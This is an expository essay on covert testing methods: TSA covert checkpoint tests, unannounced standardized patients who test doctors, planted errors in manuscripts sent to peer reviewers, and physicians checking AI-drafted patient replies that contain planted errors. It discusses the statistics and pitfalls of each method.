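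An airport could test whether screeners are becoming familiar with particular images by preparing a large pool at the start, dividing it at random into batches and releasing one batch each year. Random division should make the batches about equally hard. Suppose the catch rate for the original batch rises from 85 to 92 percent over three years, while each new batch starts at 85 or 86 percent. Most of the rise would then come from familiarity with the images. If the new batches also started at 92 percent, screeners would have become better at finding projected threats they had never seen. They might still have learned the general look of projections, so a matching rise in covert tests of constant difficulty would be stronger evidence of skill.

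Replacing the easiest images to keep scores from bunching near the maximum makes such trends harder to interpret. To get both a fair ranking and a reliable trend, an airport could keep the random batches for the trend, add harder images for the ranking, and score the two sets separately.

Comparisons over short periods avoid much of this problem. Buser used four months of data from a European airport to examine how screeners' catch rates changed during sessions of up to an hour in a remote room. The catch rate fell with time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. A change in familiarity over months can hardly explain a difference between the start and end of the same session, and because the images are selected at random, they are about equally difficult on average in both parts.

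## Covert tests at airport checkpoints

Unlike threat image projection, a covert test with a real gun or a dummy bomb also tests the scanner, the search and the written procedure. A checkpoint as a whole can perform much worse than any of its parts. In an invented example, the screener notices the object 80 percent of the time, a colleague then takes the right bag 95 percent of the time, and the search finds the object 70 percent of the time, so the checkpoint stops only 53 percent of the objects. Raising the screener's rate to 90 percent would increase that to 60 percent, but raising the search's rate to 90 percent would increase it to 68 percent. A covert test can therefore show that the search most needs improvement, which threat image projection cannot.

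### How the American tests work

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at about 440 US airports, began covert testing in September 2002. By June 2007 it had run more than 20,000 national tests of checkpoints, checked baggage and access to secure areas, according to *Transportation Security* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

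Two TSA offices have run the tests. The Office of Inspection sends teams from headquarters to look for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the machines and the rules. The Office of Security Operations, which is responsible for screening, tests whether screeners follow procedures and has relied heavily on local airport staff to do the testing. In 2018, TSA began moving all covert testing to the Office of Inspection.

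In the procedure GAO described in 2008, the Inspection team notified the airport police about half an hour before a test and the airport's federal security director five minutes before, for safety reasons. Neither was to warn the screeners. If a screener found the object, the tester identified himself and the checkpoint passed. If nobody found it, the tester continued into the departure area and the checkpoint failed. The team later showed the screeners the object and discussed the result with them. By law, a screener who fails must retrain before doing that task again.

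GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes precautions that Inspection has since added. Testers have a prepared story about their trip and may not return to the same airport within a set period. Specialists at headquarters build the objects and hide them the same way each time. The team tests several checkpoints at the same time and leaves after the first round, because once staff at one checkpoint know about the testing, staff at the others soon will too.

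Each visit produces only a few results, so a precise figure requires many visits. For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, Inspection ran 280 tests at larger airports. That many independent tests give a margin of error of at most 6 percentage points.

### 67 failures in 70 tests

The best-known result was leaked to ABC News. In spring 2015, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, ran his own covert tests. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that checkpoints failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials briefed on his classified report. In one test, a metal detector sounded an alarm, but the screener who then patted the tester down missed the fake bomb on his body.

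The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. Unnamed sources put the failure rate at about 80 percent. The report on those tests is also classified.

The 2015 failure rate was 96 percent, and methods designed for extreme rates give a 95 percent interval of about 88 to 99 percent. Bad luck can't explain the result, because even at the lower end of the interval, about seven out of eight testers would get through.

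The interval shows only how much the result might vary by chance if the same people ran more tests of the same kind. It does not estimate the share of all weapons that get through. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a checkpoint stops 90 percent of the pistols that passengers forget in their bags, but only 5 percent of dummy bombs prepared to exploit a known weakness. Seventy tests with such bombs would produce about 67 failures, but if 99 of every 100 real weapons are forgotten pistols, only about 11 percent of all real weapons get through.

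The higher figure would still matter more for stopping a terrorist who knows about the weakness, because he would exploit it. But the difficulty of the 70 tests isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how well the tests represent even a determined attacker.

TSA has argued that its own testers are unrealistically good. In 2013 its head, John Pistole, called them "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screening procedures were. That argument is harder to apply to the 2015 tests, because the inspector general told Congress that his auditors had no specialised background or training, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. The people who designed the tests may still have known the procedures well.

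The drop between the two leaked failure rates would show that screening improved only if the two rounds were equally hard, which the public can't check. If the 2017 round also had 70 tests, failures fell from 67 to 56, which is too large a drop to be plausibly due to luck. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Screeners at the European airport in the previous section found 79 percent of the objects in covert tests, but they may have been better or had easier tests. Shocking results are also more likely to leak than dull ones, so the known figures may not be typical.

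### Testers whom the screeners recognise

TSA's local airport staff also ran covert tests, under a standard programme that began in April 2007. For the first six months, TSA planned 1,600 tests in each of three groups of airports, an average of 59 at each of the 27 largest airports, 29 at each of the next 55, and 4 at each of the remaining 369. That is enough to estimate a fairly precise detection rate for each group, but TSA officials acknowledged that there were too few tests to judge any single airport or screener.

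Precise pass rates were of little use if the screeners knew about the tests. In 2015, TSA had a contractor repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates were probably too high, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). The size of the difference is not public.

Zenko quotes GAO's finding that officials at seven of ten airports had trouble recruiting testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. One small airport used new employees, members of the National Guard, and staff from the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration. Zenko adds that government employees may look out of place in a queue of travellers, and that testers who want their colleagues to succeed may unintentionally give themselves away. He also says deliberate tip-offs happen far too often in security testing, but he gives no figures.

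The contractor's results came after the local ones, so screening could have become worse in between. TSA's next programme allowed a fairer comparison because headquarters and local teams tested some of the same scenarios during the same half-year. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three half-years, the local teams recorded higher catch rates at checkpoints than the headquarters teams, and the gap exceeded the limit TSA had set for reliable results. TSA keeps both the rates and the limit secret.

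For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit. This fits the idea that screeners recognise the testers, because a familiar face matters less when the screener sees only a suitcase.

GAO's staff found other ways a test could become obvious. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as he usually did. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the local team always used the same bag. Screeners passed all three local tests that GAO observed but failed many of the 19 headquarters tests. Three tests are too few to prove much by themselves, but the result is consistent with the national data.

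Easier tests could also explain part of the gap. About 80 local teams bought some of the materials themselves and assembled their own test bags, so the difficulty varied. TSA could separate the two causes by giving half the local teams bags packed at headquarters. If those teams' catch rates fell to the headquarters level, easier bags would be the main cause, but if the rates stayed high, advance warning would be the more likely explanation.

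TSA reported the local teams' figures to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. In October 2018 it told the office that it was reviewing the data's quality and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020. It had also begun judging airport security directors partly on how closely local results matched headquarters results. This gives directors a reason to keep their own tests secret, but a director could also close the gap by warning staff when a headquarters team arrives.

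### Why a test failed

TSA can't work out what to fix from a list of passes and failures alone. In 2008, GAO listed four possible causes of failure: the screener didn't follow the procedure, the procedure was unclear, the procedure gave too little guidance for identifying the object, or the equipment didn't work. The database at TSA's Office of Inspection did not systematically record the cause.

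When inspectors decided that a machine had failed to respond, they declared the test invalid. They argued that the dummy object might have been badly made, and that a government laboratory was responsible for checking the equipment. But the laboratory did not test machines in use at airports, so discarding these tests removed much of the advantage of using a physical object.

Excluding tests as "invalid" when the machine does not respond to the dummy object can inflate the catch rate. Suppose that in 100 tests screeners find 60 objects and miss 25, and in the other 15 the machine does not respond. The checkpoint has stopped 60 percent of the objects, but excluding the 15 tests raises the rate to 71 percent. A tester can check whether the dummy is at fault by trying it on a machine known to work. If that machine responds, the failure at the checkpoint should count as a miss.

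Officials told GAO that it was difficult to identify a single cause because several things often go wrong together. But when GAO discussed particular tests with inspectors, the inspectors could usually name the cause they thought had contributed most.

In 2016, Security Operations introduced a more detailed web-based form. For each failure, the tester records the task, the step within it, and one of three root causes: the screener didn't know what to do, did it incorrectly, or didn't consider it important enough. In most of the failures that GAO observed, testers chose the same root cause, which they said they picked by default after ruling out the other two. A 2017 Department of Homeland Security evaluation also found that testers were unsure what the three categories meant.

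The task and step are probably more useful, since a tester can observe them without guessing what the screener was thinking. In early 2016, TSA analysed its covert tests and found that X-ray operators repeatedly had trouble with certain categories of objects. It tried a procedure that included having passengers take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA later introduced the procedure nationwide.

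Inspectors need to record the same details for tests that screeners pass as for tests they fail. A step that screeners skipped in 40 percent of failed tests probably made little difference if they also skipped it in 40 percent of passed tests. In 2008, GAO found that inspectors readily described good practices in conversation but didn't record them systematically.

### Random airports, chosen threats

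The 20,000 early tests could not measure national performance because Inspection had not randomly chosen the test times or the checkpoints within each airport. GAO therefore treated the results as snapshots that could reveal weaknesses, but not as a measure of how well any airport or screener performed.

A covert test can combine selection by risk with random selection by using them for different parts of the test. Since 2016, Inspection has used intelligence about likely attacks to choose what testers carry and how they carry it, then picked airports at random from the size groups it wants to study. This lets it estimate how often a particular attack would get through at airports of those sizes.

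Security Operations instead relied mainly on its managers' judgement about which procedures screeners often got wrong, so its tests overlooked some risks that TSA had already identified. TSA's 2016 risk assessment contained 20 attack scenarios involving the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations tested in fiscal year 2017 used such a lane. *Aviation Security* (Johnson, 2019), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that in April 2019 Security Operations began to set the number of tests of each kind according to the estimated likelihood of the attack.

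Changing the mix of tests also changes the overall catch rate, even if screening stays the same:

| Invented example | Catch rate | Tests in year 1 | Tests in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol in a bag | 90% | 60 | 20 |
| Concealed dummy bomb | 40% | 40 | 80 |
| Overall catch rate | | 70% | 50% |

TSA could report the results for each scenario separately or combine them with the same weights every year. The weights would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows how often attackers will try each method, and attackers may change their methods when screening changes. Fixed weights are still enough for following a trend.

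The difficulty of the tests needs the same care. TSA officials told GAO in 2008 that they didn't want airports to pass every test, because that would mean the tests were too easy to reveal weaknesses. Keeping tests hard is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can hide progress, as can projected images that get harder as screeners improve. The local programme that began in 2007 had basic, intermediate and advanced tests, and TSA planned to set performance targets only for the easier ones.

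### Testing again after the repair

Between March 2003 and June 2007, Inspection made 43 recommendations to Security Operations based on its covert tests. Security Operations acted on 25. For the other 18, it either did nothing or took steps that were not clearly related to the recommendation. Neither office ran follow-up tests to see whether the 25 changes had worked.

A follow-up round of tests should repeat the original scenario at comparable airports, with testers the screeners don't know. It also has to be large enough to detect an improvement. If a repair raises the catch rate from 5 to 20 percent, about 70 tests before and 70 after have a good chance of showing the change. A rise from 60 to 70 percent requires about 350 tests each time.

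Even a clear rise in the detection rate would not prove that screeners had become better at recognising weapons. According to GAO, TSA gave its screeners an eight-hour course on threats, equipment and procedures after the 2015 tests. Zenko attributes the longer queues of early 2016 to this retraining and other reforms. Screeners may have just searched more bags, so TSA would need to compare how many ordinary passengers' bags they opened before and after the changes.

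More money doesn't guarantee improvement either. Fishel and colleagues report that an inspector general's review of checked baggage, released in summary in 2014, found no noticeable improvement since a 2009 review, although TSA had spent $540 million on screening equipment and $11 million on training in that time.

GAO later noted that TSA had updated its procedures and technologies to address the risks found in 2015, but other repairs took a long time. TSA set up a central process for fixing weaknesses in 2015, and Inspection submitted nine weaknesses, three of them directly related to checkpoints or checked baggage. TSA closed one after two years because the responsible office had changed its policy in response to Inspection's interim findings. As of June 2019, the other eight had been open for between 13 and 39 months. Three of those eight had waited four to seven months before TSA assigned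 an office to deal with them.

TSA blamed staff and leadership changes, and the number of offices involved in technical solutions. It introduced temporary measures for some of the weaknesses, and in June 2019 it set deadlines for the main steps of the process.

Slow repairs can also distort later test results. Inspection officials told GAO that they generally avoid testing weaknesses they already understand well. That saves money, but if testers drop a scenario that usually gets past screeners, the overall catch rate rises while the weakness remains. Repeating a few tests of each open weakness would keep it in the figures until TSA fixes it.

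## Actors posing as patients

Researchers also test doctors covertly, using an invented illness in place of the gun or the dummy bomb. They train a person to present one fixed case, send that person to many doctors as an ordinary patient, and score what each doctor does. These people are usually called unannounced standardized patients, and often actors, although many have never acted professionally.

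Because the researchers invented the illness, they know the right diagnosis and treatment. Someone watching a real consultation sees what the doctor recommends but can't be sure what the patient has, as Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) point out in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*. Medical records are also unreliable. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (2020) cites findings that nearly a third of the physical examinations in the records never took place. Using actors also means that every doctor sees the same case, so those who attract very ill patients don't look worse than their colleagues.

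One visit can reveal both a miss and a false alarm. Kwan and colleagues describe an example from Nairobi in which a doctor mistakes a heart attack for pneumonia, gives no aspirin and prescribes antibiotics the patient doesn't need.

### From the script to the score

A script fixes the opening sentence, the answers to likely questions and the facts that the actor reveals only when asked. An actor who volunteers one of those facts makes the case easier. For *Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness* (2026), a study of pharmacies in Jordan, six research assistants attended an eight-hour workshop and rehearsed until they stopped volunteering these facts. Two raters scored 36 filmed rehearsals and agreed on 89 to 97 percent of the answers, depending on the item. Each assistant then made 64 visits. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality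 of Tuberculosis Care* (2025), from Pakistan, describes how 32 members of the public trained for two months and 23 of them became actors.

The actors need protection as well as practice. *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma* reports that, before a study of asthma care in rural China, the actors had a medical examination to rule out real symptoms and learned set phrases for refusing invasive procedures.

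Scoring usually follows a checklist. In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues used Dutch national standards that sort a doctor's possible actions into three groups. For a headache, asking where it hurts is obligatory, measuring blood pressure is optional, and laboratory tests are superfluous. Dutch patients register with a practice, so the actors joined the doctors' lists four months before their visits.

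Actors normally complete the checklist from memory. *Use of standardized patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care* (Das, Kwan and colleagues, 2015), a pilot study in Delhi, compared the actors' recall with audio recordings and found a correlation of 0.63. That is good enough for averages, but a hidden recorder is safer for scoring a single visit. *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, a study in urban China, used a recorder and an interview straight after the visit, and had the actors buy all the medicines doctors prescribed.

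### Overlooking the patient's circumstances

A doctor can follow the textbook and still choose the wrong treatment for a particular patient. If a man's asthma is getting worse because he has lost his job and can't afford his inhaler, a stronger drug won't help. The physician Saul Weiner and his colleagues call this kind of mistake a contextual error. In a study published in 2010, they sent actors on 399 unannounced visits to 111 internists at 14 practices, including some in Chicago and Milwaukee.

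Each of the four scripts contained a medical hint, such as wheezing at night, and a hint about the patient's life, such as unemployment. In some versions, asking about a hint revealed a complication that changed the correct treatment:

| Complication behind the hints | Visits with an error-free treatment plan |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Medical | 38% |
| Patient's circumstances | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

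The doctors asked about 63 percent of the medical hints and 51 percent of the hints about circumstances. They usually had to ask about a hint to produce a correct plan, but asking was often not enough. If the two complications had caused errors independently, about 11 percent of the plans in the last row would have been correct, so there is little sign that one complication distracted doctors from the other.

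These percentages don't show how often doctors make such errors in ordinary practice, because every visit gave them an opportunity to make one. They do suggest that doctors handle medical complications better than practical ones. According to *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, doctors who overlooked the patient's circumstances were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median excess cost of $231 per visit.

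### Tuberculosis in India and newer studies

The Delhi pilot sent 17 actors to 100 private health-care providers, of whom 29 had a conventional medical degree, 40 practised alternative medicine and 31 had few or no qualifications. The actors presented four cases, from suspected tuberculosis to a possible drug-resistant infection. The 250 visits lasted six minutes on average. Providers completed 35 percent of the essential questions and examinations and managed 21 percent of the cases correctly. They were a convenience sample who had agreed to take part, so these figures aren't estimates for Delhi as a whole. Researchers later used representative samples in other Indian cities, and in 2019 Daniels, Kwan and colleagues drew on 3,086 tuberculosis visits in India, China, Kenya and South Africa for *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*.

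Even a representative sample of doctors doesn't show what care the average patient receives. Kwan and colleagues imagine a village with one doctor who scores 0 and another who scores 100. The average doctor scores 50, but if 80 percent of patients go to the better one, the average patient's care scores 80. When the researchers weighted each visit in the Indian city of Patna by the number of people in the waiting room, the share of visits managed correctly rose. The share of patients who got unnecessary antibiotics hardly changed, because doctors who ordered the right test often prescribed antibiotics too.

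Actors can also test whether training works. In a trial with informal health providers in India, the trainers didn't know which illnesses the actors would present, so they couldn't tailor the course to them. The course helped providers manage more cases correctly but did not reduce their use of unnecessary medicines.

Newer studies have applied the method to pharmacies. For *The Knowledge–Practice Gap in Pharmacists’ Management of Suspected Meningococcal Disease* (2026), ten people made 305 visits, each to a different pharmacy, across four Saudi cities and presented the same symptoms every time. The researchers chose pharmacies for convenience rather than at random, and a single scenario can't show how pharmacists handle other emergencies.

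### Knowing the right step and taking it

To check whether doctors do poorly with actors because they don't know what to do, researchers return to the same doctors, openly play the same patient and ask what the doctor would do. In Delhi, 69 providers took this second test, and 73 percent ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test, the right next step, compared with 10 percent when an actor came unannounced. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (2017) reports correct management in 81 percent of open tests and about 36 percent of visits by actors.

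Rethans and colleagues made the two tests more alike, with trained actors in both. Thirty-four Dutch general practitioners first saw four actors in their own surgeries without knowing it. Five months after those visits, the researchers invited them to a medical school, where they saw the same four cases and had as much time as they wanted:

| Average per doctor, all four cases | Unannounced visits | Announced test |
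|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Optional actions (maximum 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors did 27 more things in the announced test, of which only 12 were obligatory and 11 were superfluous. They probably did some of the extra work because they knew they were being examined.

The total scores on the two tests had a correlation of −0.04, but this doesn't show that skill in an examination is unrelated to skill at work. With 34 doctors, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.30, and with only four cases, luck weakens any correlation. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as only 0.3. A measure that combined the share of obligatory actions with the time taken had a correlation of 0.45.

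In *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011) compared the 111 internists with 59 final-year medical students who had seen the same actors in an announced test. The internists' odds of planning appropriate care were less than half the students'. Unless the students were better than experienced doctors, the difference comes from how the two groups were tested.

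The gap doesn't always appear. In *Simulated patients in general practice*, Rethans and van Boven (1987) sent actors with symptoms of a urinary tract infection to 48 doctors, then gave the same doctors a written version of the case two months later. The overall scores were similar, but a closer analysis favoured the doctors' work with the actors. They listed more unnecessary actions on paper. Perhaps the infection is so common that doctors treat it well by routine.

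Effort and money explain part of the gap where it exists. In a study described by Kwan and colleagues, Indian doctors who worked in both public and private clinics were more likely to manage the same case correctly in the private clinic. In China, actors pretending to have a viral sore throat, which antibiotics can't cure, were prescribed antibiotics in 85 percent of visits. The figure fell to 14 percent when the actors indicated that they would buy their medicine elsewhere, so the doctor would earn nothing from the sale.

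Money doesn't fully explain the mistakes doctors make. Doctors in India were more likely to manage suspected drug-resistant tuberculosis correctly if the actor brought a positive laboratory report, even though doing so could cost them income from repeat visits. In Nairobi, staff at crowded clinics asked fewer questions than staff at quiet ones, but staff at the same clinic asked about as many on busy days as on quiet days, so being busy may not be the cause.

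An open test also tells the doctor that there is probably something to find. In ordinary practice, most coughs are harmless, and a doctor may reasonably wait to see whether one clears up. Some apparent failures to act may therefore be decisions to act later. The Dutch doctors completed only 34 percent of the obligatory actions in a diabetes check-up, and explained that they would normally spread these over several visits.

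### What a few visits can't measure

Kwan and colleagues explain that researchers have validated the method only for single visits. An actor can't fake a fracture or a pregnancy, and shouldn't present a condition likely to lead to hospital admission or extensive procedures. Actors also describe their symptoms more clearly than many real patients do, which may make their cases easier to diagnose. A test that relies on actors therefore provides little evidence of how a doctor handles injuries or long illnesses.

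Individual doctors get too few visits to be ranked fairly. If one doctor manages 40 percent of cases correctly and another manages 60 percent, the weaker doctor would match or beat the stronger about 40 percent of the time after four visits each. Rethans and colleagues warn that four cases are too few to generalise beyond them. Averages for a clinic or a region are much more dependable, provided enough different actors take part.

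The number of actors matters because doctors may respond to something about a particular person. In an experiment in Mumbai, some actors asked for a free test if the doctor ordered one without offering a voucher for it. The share who got a voucher for a chest X-ray rose from 20 to 29 percent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences between individual actors.

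Actors' visits, like covert tests at checkpoints, can assess more than one person's work. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014) also had actors assess the medical assistants and how easy the clinic was to navigate. If a doctor misses depression because an assistant never asked the screening questions, training the doctor won't solve the problem.

### When doctors recognise the actor

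Doctors seldom recognise a well-prepared actor. The Dutch doctors detected none in 156 visits, although they knew that actors would come at some point. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* found detection rates of about 3 percent in three reports. In Delhi, providers recognised actors in 11 of 232 visits (5 percent). The follow-up survey didn't cover another 18 visits, and if providers recognised the actor in all of them, the rate would be 12 percent.

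Low detection rates depend partly on how hard researchers check whether doctors suspected the actors. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (2024), a study in China, reported a rate of zero because no doctor voiced a suspicion.

Doctors recognised actors much more often in a study where two actors visited each of 56 trainee family doctors, posing as patients with insomnia or with high blood pressure caused by alcohol. The trainees recognised the actor in 45 of 104 visits. Some actors came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients, or didn't behave like heavy drinkers.

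The trainees scored substantially higher when they recognised the actor. The difference remained when the researchers compared two visits to the same trainee, so it wasn't only because better trainees spotted more actors. But a trainee who asks more questions also has more chances to notice an inconsistent answer. Dropping the visits in which a trainee recognised the actor could therefore make that trainee's score too low, as with blind laboratory samples.

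### Clinic time and consent

Actors take up time that real patients could have used. The Delhi visits took 25 hours in total, or about 15 minutes per provider, which seems little time for finding that most cases were mismanaged. Using actors is harder to justify where patients wait months for an appointment.

Weiner's work at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs drew objections in 2015, during a scandal over waiting times. Mike Coffman, who chaired the oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2015), complained in a letter that actors had taken up veterans' appointments and laboratory tests. He also objected that doctors knew patients would carry microphones, which could bias the results. The staff union had asked why the doctors hadn't signed consent forms. No design can fully meet the objections about both bias and consent, because asking doctors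 for consent tells them about the test.

Project staff replied to the union that an ethics board had classified the project as quality improvement, not research, so it didn't need research consent. Staff removed names before sharing results, and doctors faced no consequences for ignoring the results. According to the letter, the project had by then begun recruiting real veterans to record their own visits. This frees the appointments that actors would have used, but the researchers no longer know the correct diagnosis in advance, and every doctor sees different patients. The letter also reports a complaint that staff had pressed one veteran at least four times to take part.

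Asking doctors well in advance is a reasonable compromise. Rethans and colleagues obtained written consent at least a year before the visits and didn't say when the actors would come. But only 31 percent of the doctors they invited agreed, and those who refused may have been worse doctors. *Simulation-based education* also warns that clinicians may feel betrayed when they learn about a visit, even if they agreed to it months earlier.

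The case for testing without individual consent is strongest when volunteers would give a misleading picture and the results don't identify anyone. Discrimination is an example, since clinicians are unlikely to report their own. *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* (2026) describes randomly varying the actors' characteristics to see whether clinicians treat some patients worse, and examines the ethics of this partial deception. Such studies can still provoke strong opposition. In 2011, some physicians objected to the deception when the US health department planned to use "mystery shoppers" to study access to primary care. The department shelved the study within days of the first press report, according to Relias Media's *"Mystery patient" research*.

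Dutch pharmacies can sign up for covert tests. *Using simulated patient methodology to assess sick day guidance in community pharmacy* (2025) describes a service that sends an actor four times a year for an annual fee. Each pharmacy gets a report that compares it with the average and the best performer.

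## Experiments with errors planted in manuscripts, code and AI output

Editors of scientific journals can test their reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and sending it out for review as usual. Researchers now test people who check AI output in much the same way. The journal experiments are a useful baseline for the newer ones because they show how much people miss when no AI is involved.

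### One altered paper and 420 reviewers

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers on the journal's list, and 221 returned a report. The average report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and that 16 percent of the reviewers found none.

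The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither condition made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found. One of the five groups received the paper as an ordinary submission and didn't know about the study. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the other groups.

This result may not contradict the CDC's experience with laboratories, which did worse on disguised samples. Each group in the BMJ trial returned only about 44 reports. If individual scores typically varied by 1.3 errors around the average (a guess), the comparison could easily have missed a difference of half an error, a quarter of the average score. A reviewer also has fewer ways to give a known test special treatment than a laboratory, which can run a sample three times.

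Some reviewers were probably better or more careful than others. If all of them had been equally likely to mention each error, about 12 percent would have found none by chance, or fewer if some errors were easier to find than others. In fact, 16 percent found none, which is a little more than chance would easily explain.

Some evidence suggests that scores of this kind reflect the quality of ordinary reviewing. Editors had rated the everyday reports of 124 reviewers from 1 to 5, and these reviewers also read a flawed, fictitious manuscript. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported. However, editors may like reports that list many problems, so the correlation doesn't prove that the highly rated reviewers caught more real errors.

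In *Peer review*, Martyn (2011) discusses the BMJ experiment, which he helped to run, through an imagined conversation between an editor and Socrates. When the editor complains about the poor results, Socrates gets him to admit that hardly anyone trains reviewers, and that he has put some effort into showing that untrained people are bad at a difficult job.

### Whether training helps

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested training for BMJ reviewers. The researchers disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers, roughly half of those considered, agreed to take part, and all were asked to review the first paper. One group then attended a day-long workshop, another received a package for studying at home, and a third got no training. The second paper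 followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 percent, according to Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a later analysis of the same trial. The results after training were only slightly better:

| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
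|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

The differences on the second paper were statistically significant. On the third they were not, after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's first score and for the number of comparisons, and they concluded that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared. The trained reviewers' scores rose slightly between the two papers, but the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the change. Practice may have helped the untrained reviewers. The third paper may also have been easier, which could have raised everyone's score, but it isn't obvious why it would have raised the untrained group's more.

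In *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, takes a slightly more favourable view. On average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine major errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.90). Trained reviewers still missed nearly two thirds of the errors. These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers, and the averages match those in the third BMJ paper so closely that it is almost certainly the same trial. Cochrane's result is therefore not independent support.

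Training may also have made reviewers stricter rather than more perceptive. On the second paper, 92 percent of the home-study group and 84 percent of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76 percent of the untrained group. All three papers in the study deserved rejection, so a reviewer who had merely learned to reject everything would have looked as good as one who had become better at finding errors.

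### What a short report leaves out

Reviewers don't report everything they notice. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. A reviewer who sees that a trial assigned its patients in a biased way may see little point in adding that the discussion overlooks earlier work.

Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, even though they had every reason to list what the authors needed to fix. This suggests that stopping early was not the main reason for the low scores. Reviewers caught the biased assignment of patients more often than any other error. Schroter and colleagues found that over 60 percent of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40 percent of those who did not reject it. Some of the reviewers who rejected a paper may have stopped early,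 but most of the others seem to have missed the error altogether.

The reviewers' situation was also unusual because they knew the papers belonged to a study and the BMJ didn't pay them. Some looked up the topic and found the published articles that the papers came from. A few of these reviewers assumed the work must be good, while others realised someone had tampered with it and searched harder. The reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from somewhat better reviewers.

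Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, but extra reviewers help less when some errors are hard for all of them to catch. If each reviewer had a 30 percent chance of catching any given error, three reviewers working separately would together find 66 percent of the errors. If half the errors instead had a 50 percent chance of being caught and the other half a 10 percent chance, the average would still be 30 percent, but three reviewers would find only 57 percent of all the errors and 27 percent of the hard half. In the BMJ trial, reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study, and adding a third reviewer with the same habits would probably not have changed that much.

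### Physicians and drafted replies

Some American clinics now use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors online. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 primary-care physicians check such drafts. In a simulation, each physician saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them as a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

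In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. The average physician missed about two thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four. That physician may have been unusually careful or just lucky. If all 20 had the same one-in-three chance of correcting each error, there would be a 22 percent chance that at least one of them corrected all four.

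Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unchanged. Another four to eight edited each draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful checking would have counted this second group as careful. This matters because researchers who study AI drafts in clinics often measure how much of the text clinicians change, as *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes.

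Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75 percent thought they were safe to use. These opinions are more reasonable than the miss rate suggests. Four of the 18 drafts (22 percent) had a planted error, but a physician who caught only one had seen a problem in about 6 percent of the drafts.

The experiment is good evidence that physicians can miss serious errors in drafts like these, but a much weaker estimate of how often they do. The researchers chose four errors, and another four might have been far easier or harder to catch. The experiment also provides no usable false-alarm rate, because a doctor who edits one of the other 14 drafts may only be making a correct reply sound friendlier.

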